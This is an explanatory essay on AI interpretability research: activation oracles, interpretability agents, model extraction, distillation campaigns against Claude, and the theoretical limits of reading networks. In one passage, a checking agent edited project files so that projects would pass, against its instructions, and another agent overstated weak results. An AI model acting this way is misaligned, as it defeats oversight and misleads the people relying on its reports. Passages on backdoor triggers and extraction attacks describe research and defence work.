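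The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the activations it had received. Training took 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer type for one with 70 billion. The team also made an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, so the method isn't limited to small research models.

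In the hardest tests, the oracle had to recover information that a model had learned in training but that did not appear in the prompt. Twenty models had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" or "moon" without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle saw activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, it was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku. These scores are low, but they show that an oracle can recover some of this information.

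But the oracle is itself a black box, and its answers come without supporting evidence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrong and gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Its answers also don't explain how the model produced an activation or what the model will do with it.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports more serious problems. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers asked for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs nearby words from the activations and bases its answer on them. If the text contains "I'm furious", an oracle that reports anger may be giving the user no more information than the text itself.

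Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, tried to fix this in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second half using activations from the first. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half alone. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They say the oracle still frequently makes things up.

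They also defend the original oracles on one point. An oracle had scored 50% on a test for flattery, no better than guessing, because it answered "no" to nearly everything. But if an example where "yes" was correct were paired with one where "no" was correct, the oracle would have given "yes" a higher probability on the first example 83% of the time.

Asking repeatedly and keeping only answers that agree also makes the results more reliable, but it leaves many cases unanswered. In the tests on Taboo words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed on a word, that word was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

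Checking whether answers agree wouldn't catch an oracle that makes the same mistake every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fine-tuning had left with a blind spot for one concept. According to a plain-language account of the same work, an ordinary oracle could still recover the information. The failing oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

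### Searching instead of training

An oracle is trained on activations and the texts they came from. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) examined whether an oracle learns anything that a good search of such data wouldn't find. The researchers stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each activation with its surrounding text, and gave the database to an agent called HARP. It runs on GPT-4o mini and needs no training.

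HARP gets an activation without the text that produced it. It looks up the most similar activations in the database, reads their texts, and guesses what they have in common. Then it removes that theme from the activation and searches again. Suppose the activation is (5, 3) and the nearest texts are all about music. If music corresponds to the direction (1, 0), removing it leaves (0, 3), and the next search might return texts about prices. The original text may have been about the price of concert tickets.

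HARP did better than both an activation oracle and a sparse dictionary at listing the main subjects of a passage. It also did better at recognising a given concept, especially when the wrong examples were on a closely related subject. The test had only 48 of those difficult examples across ten concepts, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

The abstract also says that HARP is better at uncovering secrets, but the results are mixed. On the Taboo words, the oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and the dictionary 51%. HARP won only on a second test, working out whether a model had learned to treat its user as male or female, by 94% to 91%. (The 80% isn't comparable with the 21% from Karvonen and colleagues, because this test read different activations and accepted related words, such as "music" for "song".)

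The oracle beat HARP by only seven points on the Taboo words, even though HARP made just one search per question. Much of what oracles now reveal could therefore come from matching activations to similar texts. This doesn't prove that oracles work this way, or that better ones couldn't go further. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for tests that search alone can't pass.

HARP also depends on having the right texts in its database. It did badly on summaries of US legislation until the researchers added legal documents. They knew to add these because they knew what the passages were about, but someone investigating an unknown behaviour might not know which documents are missing.

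### Finding one feature among 131,072

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on a narrower task with a reference answer. Each agent got a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filings, and had to find the best feature for it in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2. It could write its own test texts and see which features they activated. The researchers then compared the agent's choice with a feature selected by experts, on three scores:

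- **Rank** measures how strongly the feature stands out from the rest of the dictionary on relevant texts. The experts' choice gets 100 by definition.
- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates relevant texts from misleading ones, such as an English text about Portuguese.
- **Steering** measures whether adding the feature to the model's activations makes it write about the concept, or in the language.

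| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' choice | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |

The differences between these three agents are too small to matter, since scores varied by about as much from run to run. Grok 4.6 had the best steering score, 31.5. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that recognise a concept, but much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. For example, a feature can be active whenever a text is in Portuguese but have little effect on which language the model writes in.

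The agents' experiments were often well designed. While looking for a feature for cats, Opus 5 found one that scored 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it.

But the same model had the evidence it needed to choose a feature for Portuguese and misread it. In its own tests, the feature it chose had scored 3.8 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English translation. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It picked a feature that scored 70 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called that response negligible.

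No one has yet published results on this benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than Opus 5 at ordinary reverse engineering. The "expert" row also doesn't measure how well a typical researcher would do in the same time, because it shows a carefully chosen answer.

### Answers the agent already knew

A more common way to test an agent is to give it a problem that people have solved and see whether it reaches the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published circuits to test an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 in this way. One was the circuit that identifies who gets the drink in Sun and Toneva's sentence about John and Mary. The agent was given the parts of each circuit and had to work out what each part did. It could check which words an attention head attended to, or replace the head's output with its output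 on a different sentence.

The agent ran an average of 14 experiments per part, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But Opus 4.1 did about as well when it couldn't choose experiments and wrote its explanation in one go from a fixed set of results.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

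The biggest problem was that Opus 4.1 could answer from memory. When the researchers asked it about the John-and-Mary circuit, it listed the heads and their jobs without running anything. The problem was easy to overlook because the model had never mentioned recognising the circuit during the test, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. But one explanation, written from the fixed set of results, used the paper's phrase "name mover". For other circuits, the model could guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

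To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed the results with shuffled ones. The agent's explanations hardly got worse until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then they became much worse. So the agent did use the evidence, at least when it contradicted what the agent remembered. The agent may have done well with moderate noise because it could still see the pattern, or because it already knew the answer.

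Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If an agent says two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights, and the model's output should barely change if the agent is right. Groupings that did well on this test tended to match the published ones more closely, though there was almost no relationship for one of the five circuits they tried. The test checks only the grouping, so an agent could correctly put two heads together and still be wrong about what they do.

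SRE-Bench avoided the memory problem by using new programs, and interpretability researchers could do the same by training new networks. Networks compiled with Tracr would also have a known answer, though they are tidier than trained ones.

### Checking the experiments

A correct conclusion can also come from a bad experiment, and few reviewers have time to rerun experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a project's report and code, runs the code, repeats the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for other models or data.

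In an evaluation of 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, more than 90% had at least one problem that made them hard to reproduce. In one, an AI agent said that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the agent measured its success on just the first 20 examples without saying so.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 they missed. When it could read the reports but not run code, its agreement with the experts fell sharply. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people.

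The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer, so some of the 51 extra problems may be debatable. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers had to restrict its access to the files.

### Reading weights as text

All these agents work with activations or run experiments on a model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could learn something about a network from its weights alone. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, with no tools, and asked which video game the network had learned to play. Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence.

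This task was easier than it sounds because each input stood for one square of the game's grid, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" (Goedecke, 2026, *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*). About 16,000 of the weights connect these inputs to the first layer. Goedecke used three lines of Python to map the squares with the largest weights, and the map showed the player's movements. In Breakout, these form a horizontal line at the bottom. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do the same kind of task.

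Astra also repaired a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, this time with the help of code. It raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the weights. The model had been getting stuck in loops, a fault its developers had already described. Astra found a cause in the weights and removed it. Goedecke thinks a good human researcher could have done this too. Even so, the repair is a stronger result than a label, because the repaired model's behaviour confirms that Astra found something that mattered.

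The evidence for the other claims is uneven. Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that some of the eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to simple problems. Takehi and colleagues published complete logs, so other people can check them.

### From parts to a whole model

Agents can already write test texts, run hundreds of experiments and suggest labels worth checking. Nobody has shown that they can combine such findings into a complete and faithful account of a leading model. The agents in these tests examined one feature, one activation or one circuit at a time, mostly in models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

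An AI company could pay for an agent to run experiments on every part of a large model, so the amount of work may not be the main obstacle. Kimi K3 has roughly 80,000 experts, the sub-networks that process its tokens. An agent that ran 14 experiments on each, as Opus 4.1 did for each part of a circuit, would run just over a million in total. However, each expert contains many neurons, and the results would cover only one type of prompt.

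The company would then have 80,000 descriptions and no published answers to compare them with. It could use the descriptions to predict what the model will do on new inputs, a test that Sharkey and colleagues suggest. This would test the descriptions as a combined explanation of the model rather than one by one. None of the agents described here has attempted it on a complete language model.

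## Copying a model's behaviour through its outputs

The agents in the previous section worked with a model's weights or activations. Someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. Outsiders have still used outputs to recover the exact weights of very small networks and a few details of the architecture of much larger ones. They have also trained imitations of a model on its outputs.

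Copying a model's behaviour through its outputs is called model extraction or model stealing. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to work by Tramèr and others in 2016. It distinguishes between aiming for accuracy, where the copy only has to do the job as well as the original, and aiming for fidelity, where the copy has to behave the same way as the original. If an image model mistakes huskies for wolves, a high-fidelity copy must make the same mistake.

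### Exact copies of very small networks

Exact recovery began with ReLU networks. The graph of the absolute-value network bends at zero, where one neuron switches off and the other switches on. A larger ReLU network has many such bends, and an attacker can use each one to learn about a neuron's weights. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and others first showed how to make a nearly bit-for-bit copy of a two-layer network in 2019. Their method needed the network's gradients, which ordinary users don't get. Jagielski and others then estimated the gradients from outputs alone, and later attacks worked on deeper networks.

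*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats copying a model through its outputs as a form of code-breaking. Cipher designers try to stop anyone from working out the key by choosing inputs and studying the outputs, whereas neural network designers mainly aim for accuracy, which does nothing to protect the weights.

A successful attacker gets a copy that behaves like the original, although its neurons may be in a different order or have different scales. The attacker then has the copy's weights but no explanation of how they produce its behaviour, which is the same position researchers are in when they begin studying an open-weight model.

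In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons why these attacks did not work on commercial language models. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. They also use attention, use activation functions other than ReLU, and round their outputs. Finally, they are far larger than the networks the attacks could copy, such as the paper's example with three layers and 100 neurons.

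Researchers have since worked on several of these obstacles, though none of this work recovers a model with billions of weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) targets a defence against extraction. It cites papers on attention models, other activation functions, and networks that return a label instead of a score, as well as one arguing that rounding the outputs is "not a free defense". *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image-processing networks whose layout the attacker doesn't know.

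### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two commercial OpenAI language models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also learned the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent a token between layers, and it often indicates the model's overall size. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the results. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld them at OpenAI's request. They did not extract those models' final layers, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

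The outputs revealed the width because the final layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from a short list of numbers. The width is the length of that list, and the scores can vary in only that many independent ways. With a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, the third score might always be the sum of the first two.

The method measures the width a model actually uses. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it gave 757. Carlini and colleagues found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions, which accounts for the difference.

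The final layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model on which the researchers also tested their method, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its final layer has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. For the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. The outputs don't fully determine even that layer's weights, because changes to the layer before it could offset certain changes and leave every output the same.

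The attack therefore achieves none of the four kinds of success. It produces neither a working copy of the model nor an imitation, and it reveals almost nothing about how the model reaches its answers. It did, however, uncover a fact that OpenAI had kept secret.

The attack relied on features that showed developers the probabilities of likely tokens and let them adjust those probabilities. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a model's owner could make the attack return a false width. They altered GPT-2 Small so that its width appeared to be 1,024, with little effect on its predictions.

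They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that part of the problem is that the outputs don't contain the necessary information. In Khilar's toy network, each of 32 neurons has 64 weights, but the inputs vary in only eight independent directions, so each neuron's weights can change in the other 56 without affecting any output. Across the layer's 2,048 weights, that allows 32 × 56 = 1,792 independent adjustments that leave the outputs unchanged.

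Khilar has not proved that the same holds for real language models, whose inputs are far more varied. The argument also matters less to a thief than to someone who wants the original weights. If a weight never affects the output, a thief can put any number there and still have a working copy. A thief still has to find weights that work, and Khilar's result doesn't show how hard that is.

### Training an imitator

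Distillation avoids that problem by training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and any weights that produce similar answers.

A student learns more from each answer if it sees the teacher's probabilities as well as the text. Suppose the teacher completes "Your book is overdue, so you must pay a" with "fine". A student that sees only the text learns that "fine" is a good next word. One that also sees the probabilities might learn that "fee" was a close second and "visit" was very unlikely. AI companies can use the full probabilities when they distil their own models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that outsiders can't do this with commercial models, because the interfaces don't reveal enough. Most of what people now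 call distillation is training on text that another model wrote.

Training a student model on another model's outputs reproduces, at best, the original's behaviour, and usually only on the kinds of task in the training text. It doesn't show how the original produces that behaviour. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku inaccurately describes its own arithmetic as carrying the one. A student trained on that description would learn to repeat it, but might add numbers in a way that matches neither the description nor Haiku's actual method. Finding out would require reverse engineering the student.

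### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and tool use. It also said that MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

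The numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names seven companies and gives much larger figures for some of them:

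| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
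| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The periods differ, so the table can't show which company copied most intensively. Better detection may also explain some of the increase.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept exchanges for training. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

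Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning around the release of the R1 model in early 2025. Anthropic notes that Google published its own report on hostile distillation in 2026.

Public replies have mostly disputed the accusations in general terms. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

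A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, gave a more specific answer in July, after US officials claimed that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Fable 5 was released to the public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote sarcastically, as quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3. They don't rule out distillation from older Claude models, and according to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Claude Opus.

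Anthropic has since tried to make Claude harder to copy. It says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, and Anthropic may miss some copying, especially when a company buys transcripts from someone else.

Another defence is to make a model's outputs less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that student models performed worse when trained on rewritten versions of a teacher model's reasoning. Telling the teacher to write reasoning that would be bad for training was not enough, and the students' accuracy stayed within 3% of the result with normal reasoning.

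### How much ability the copies gain

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student learned from them. To measure that, a company would have to train the same model with and without the teacher's text and compare the results. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but its September report gives no scores. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since the companies are its competitors and it has cited the campaigns to support restricting chip exports to China.

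In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development and cited its scale as evidence. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1, so they could have helped only with later versions.

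Lambert thinks the effect is much smaller. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. The open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in the stage where a model learns from example answers. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

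The September figures weaken that last judgement, because DeepSeek's two-week total was about 80 times as large. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But more text doesn't bring a proportional gain. Lambert says developers have typically used around a million prompts for this stage, and that text from a stronger teacher sometimes makes a student worse.

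The main argument against a large effect is that a store of Claude's answers can't replace the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model must learn mostly from its own attempts. The model tries many problems, an automatic check marks its answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3's release, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as companies do more reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a model needs examples to get started in a new field, such as advanced physics.

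*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument and cites a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained alongside R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This approach worked, though less efficiently. The essay adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but that having a model write them is much cheaper. The author says Zyphra also distils from other models.

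DeepSeek's experiment shows that a company can do without distilled reasoning, but it doesn't show how much time or money distillation saves. Companies can also use a teacher model for more than copying its answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge other models' answers. Such help could affect the stage that Lambert considers most important. He doubts that it has had a substantial effect so far, partly because the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders at scale.

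Some Chinese models occasionally say that they are Claude. Lambert attributes this to Claude's text in their training data. People often cite it as evidence of copying, but it shows very little about whether the models gained Claude's abilities, because a model can learn to say "I'm Claude" without learning to program like Claude.

### What a copy leaves out

A student can match its teacher in ordinary use and still lack behaviour that the teacher shows only in rare circumstances. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested this with small Qwen and Gemma models. They trained some teachers on the questions of a benchmark, and others to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. They then trained students on the teachers' replies to ordinary prompts, or on the probabilities behind those replies:

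| Test | Teachers | Students before distillation | After training on text | After training on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 57% and 65% | 26.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 81% and 89% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals when the trigger is present | 99% and 100% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The figures for students are averages over four models. Students trained on text learned some of the benchmark knowledge but almost none of the hidden refusals. Those trained on the probabilities often learned to refuse as well, in one case 85.5% of the time, although their training data had no examples of the trigger working.

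The difference may arise because the hidden behaviour leaves small traces in the probabilities of words the teacher doesn't output, and a student trained only on the finished text doesn't receive those traces. Commercial models mostly provide text, so a copy made from their outputs would probably lose a back door like this one, just as a program rebuilt from its observed behaviour would.

The students also gained only a small part of their teachers' benchmark knowledge, and some of their improvement may have had another cause. Mansurov and colleagues found that students improved on GPQA even when trained only on lists of numbers written by the teacher. For the smallest Qwen model, however, lists from a benchmark-trained teacher raised the score by 3.5 points, while lists from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark raised it by 2. The difference of 1.5 points is three questions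 on a test of 198. On ARC-Challenge, the same comparison gave a much clearer difference of 8.9 points.

The experiment tested one kind of hidden behaviour in models with at most about four billion parameters, and each student came from the same family as its teacher. Other kinds of rare behaviour might be more likely to transfer to the student. For example, if the text collected from the teacher includes both the trigger and the response, the student can learn the connection directly.

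Safeguards may disappear for a similar reason. Anthropic says that Claude's protections against misuse don't transfer to distilled models. A company that collects mostly coding tasks will have few examples of Claude refusing dangerous requests, and some of Claude's protections are filters outside the model.

The outputs don't reveal the full training data either. A model sometimes repeats a passage it has memorised. This is evidence that the passage was in its training data, but it gives little information about the rest. Two developers could also train models on different texts and get the same answers to every question an outsider asks.

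No one has published a way to recover all the weights of a frontier model from its outputs. A company that distils Claude gets a model with different weights, and anyone who wanted Claude's weights would have to steal them.

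## Could a sufficiently powerful AI read any other AI?

Suppose someone obtained Claude's weights and all the code around them. Could an AI analyst far more capable than today's use them to work out everything the system does? Mathematicians have proved that no analyst, however capable, can do this for every possible system, but their proofs don't rule out an analyst that can read most of the systems people actually train.

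### The argument for yes

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed giving one AI full access to another's trained network and having it rewrite what the network has learned as ordinary code. People would then run that code instead of the network, and a mathematical proof would show that it meets their requirements. They argue that neural networks outperform other software because they are good at learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as efficiently.

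The reasoning behind such a proposal has five premises:

1. The code and weights determine what the system computes.
2. Anyone who has them therefore has all the information needed to understand it.
3. A capable enough analyst can extract that information.
4. The analyst can state the result briefly enough to be useful.
5. Someone can check that the result is right.

### What the weights leave out

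A network's code and weights determine its output for any given input, provided the input includes any random numbers used to choose its words. But a working system also receives inputs that aren't in its files. A shopping assistant that reads web pages may recommend a different kettle tomorrow because a shop has edited its page. An analyst can work out from the code and weights how the assistant would respond to a particular page, but can't use them to predict what the page will say.

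If a model sends certain messages to a remote server and acts on the reply, its weights may show that it does this, but not how the server chooses the reply. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that analysts can reconstruct certain back doors, but the proof excludes such systems and assumes that the analyst has the system prompt and all other configuration data. The first premise holds under these two conditions.

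The second premise then holds for questions about behaviour but not for questions about purpose, since the four weights of the absolute-value network would be the same whether it was built for a thermostat or a ruler.

### Rice's theorem and finite machines

Rice's theorem is the best-known reason to doubt that an analyst can always extract the information. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. No method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

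If a tool could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "overdue", it could also tell whether any given program eventually finishes. You could switch off that program's printing and add a last line that prints "overdue", so that the new program prints the word exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can tell whether every program finishes, so the "overdue" tool can't exist either.

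The theorem holds however intelligent the analyst is, but it assumes programs with unlimited memory and running time. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens and does a limited amount of arithmetic on each, so an analyst could in principle run it on every possible input and record the results. But a model with LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10²⁸ years. Whether the analyst can work out everything the model does therefore depends on finding a shortcut.

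*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, considers whether Rice's theorem has a counterpart for finite programs. Some properties are easy to decide. For example, an analyst can find out whether a program returns 0 when given 0 by running it. A more careful conjecture is that reading the code never makes a question feasible to answer if running the program doesn't. The paper shows that this is false when the analyst only has to be right about a certain set of programs, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so having the code can sometimes help enormously. It leaves the conjecture open for methods that must work on all programs.

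Rice's theorem also has little to do with how hard any particular program is to understand. People have written and debugged software for decades despite it, and GPT-6 Astra understood most of the unfamiliar programs in SRE-Bench.

### Proving one fact about a network

An analyst may need only one fact about a network, for example that its output never falls below zero. Checking this for the absolute-value network takes four cases, because each of its two neurons is either on or off. The two are never on together. The output is positive if one is on and zero if both are off.

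An analyst can prove a fact about a ReLU network for infinitely many inputs, without running the network, by checking every combination of neurons being on or off. But the number of combinations doubles with each neuron, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If a network violates a property, an example of the violation is quick to confirm, but no known method can quickly find such an example, or rule one out, for every network. Even with a computer a million times faster, an analyst who checks the combinations one by one can handle only 20 more neurons in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

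Katz and colleagues then did much better than this on real networks. Their tool, Reluplex, considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary, and it could ignore many neurons altogether. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Among other things, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks report no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

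Three hundred neurons is still tiny compared with a language model. But the aircraft networks show that an NP-complete problem can have many manageable cases, and that an analyst can prove something important about a network without explaining how it works.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Explaining the mechanism raises similar problems. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also make up a large part of every transformer. In one task, the analyst gets a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a set of neurons within that limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input when the rest are removed.

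Finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on a single input is also NP-complete. It stays hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every input. An analyst can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs requires ruling out any exception, which is as difficult as the verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

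Other tasks are easy, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another. An analyst only has to run the examples and compare. It is also easy to find a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The analyst can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that at least one popular automatic tool is suited to this easier problem, which could explain why some published circuits look right in tests but fail on other inputs.

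*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, with the amount growing roughly with the square of the number of components examined. If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as computer scientists believe, a method this fast can't always find the smallest circuit.

All these results concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is mostly mixed results from current tools, so it may reflect poor tools as much as difficult networks.

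### Can an owner make a program unreadable?

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to hinder the analyst. To keep a program's workings secret, its owner can obfuscate it, which means changing the program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Ideally, people could then learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn from the program's inputs and outputs alone.

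Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program's code reveal no more than black-box access would. They constructed a family of programs for which anyone who has code that computes the same function, however scrambled, can quickly reconstruct the original source, while someone with only black-box access can't feasibly learn even one particular bit of it.

A simplified version of such a program contains two secret numbers and returns the second when given the first. It also accepts other programs as input and runs each one on the first number. If the other program returns the second number, the original program reveals both secrets. Someone with the code can feed the program to itself, which passes this test and reveals the numbers. With only black-box access, they would have to write a program that passes without knowing either number.

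Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It shows that no obfuscator protects every program, but an owner might still be able to keep analysts from reading a particular program.

The same paper defined a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell which of them was obfuscated. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proved that this is possible for all programs of manageable size, written as circuits, if four cryptographic assumptions hold in a strong form. Two of the assumptions concern solving linear equations that contain errors. The third concerns a kind of algebraic group, and the fourth requires a random-number generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

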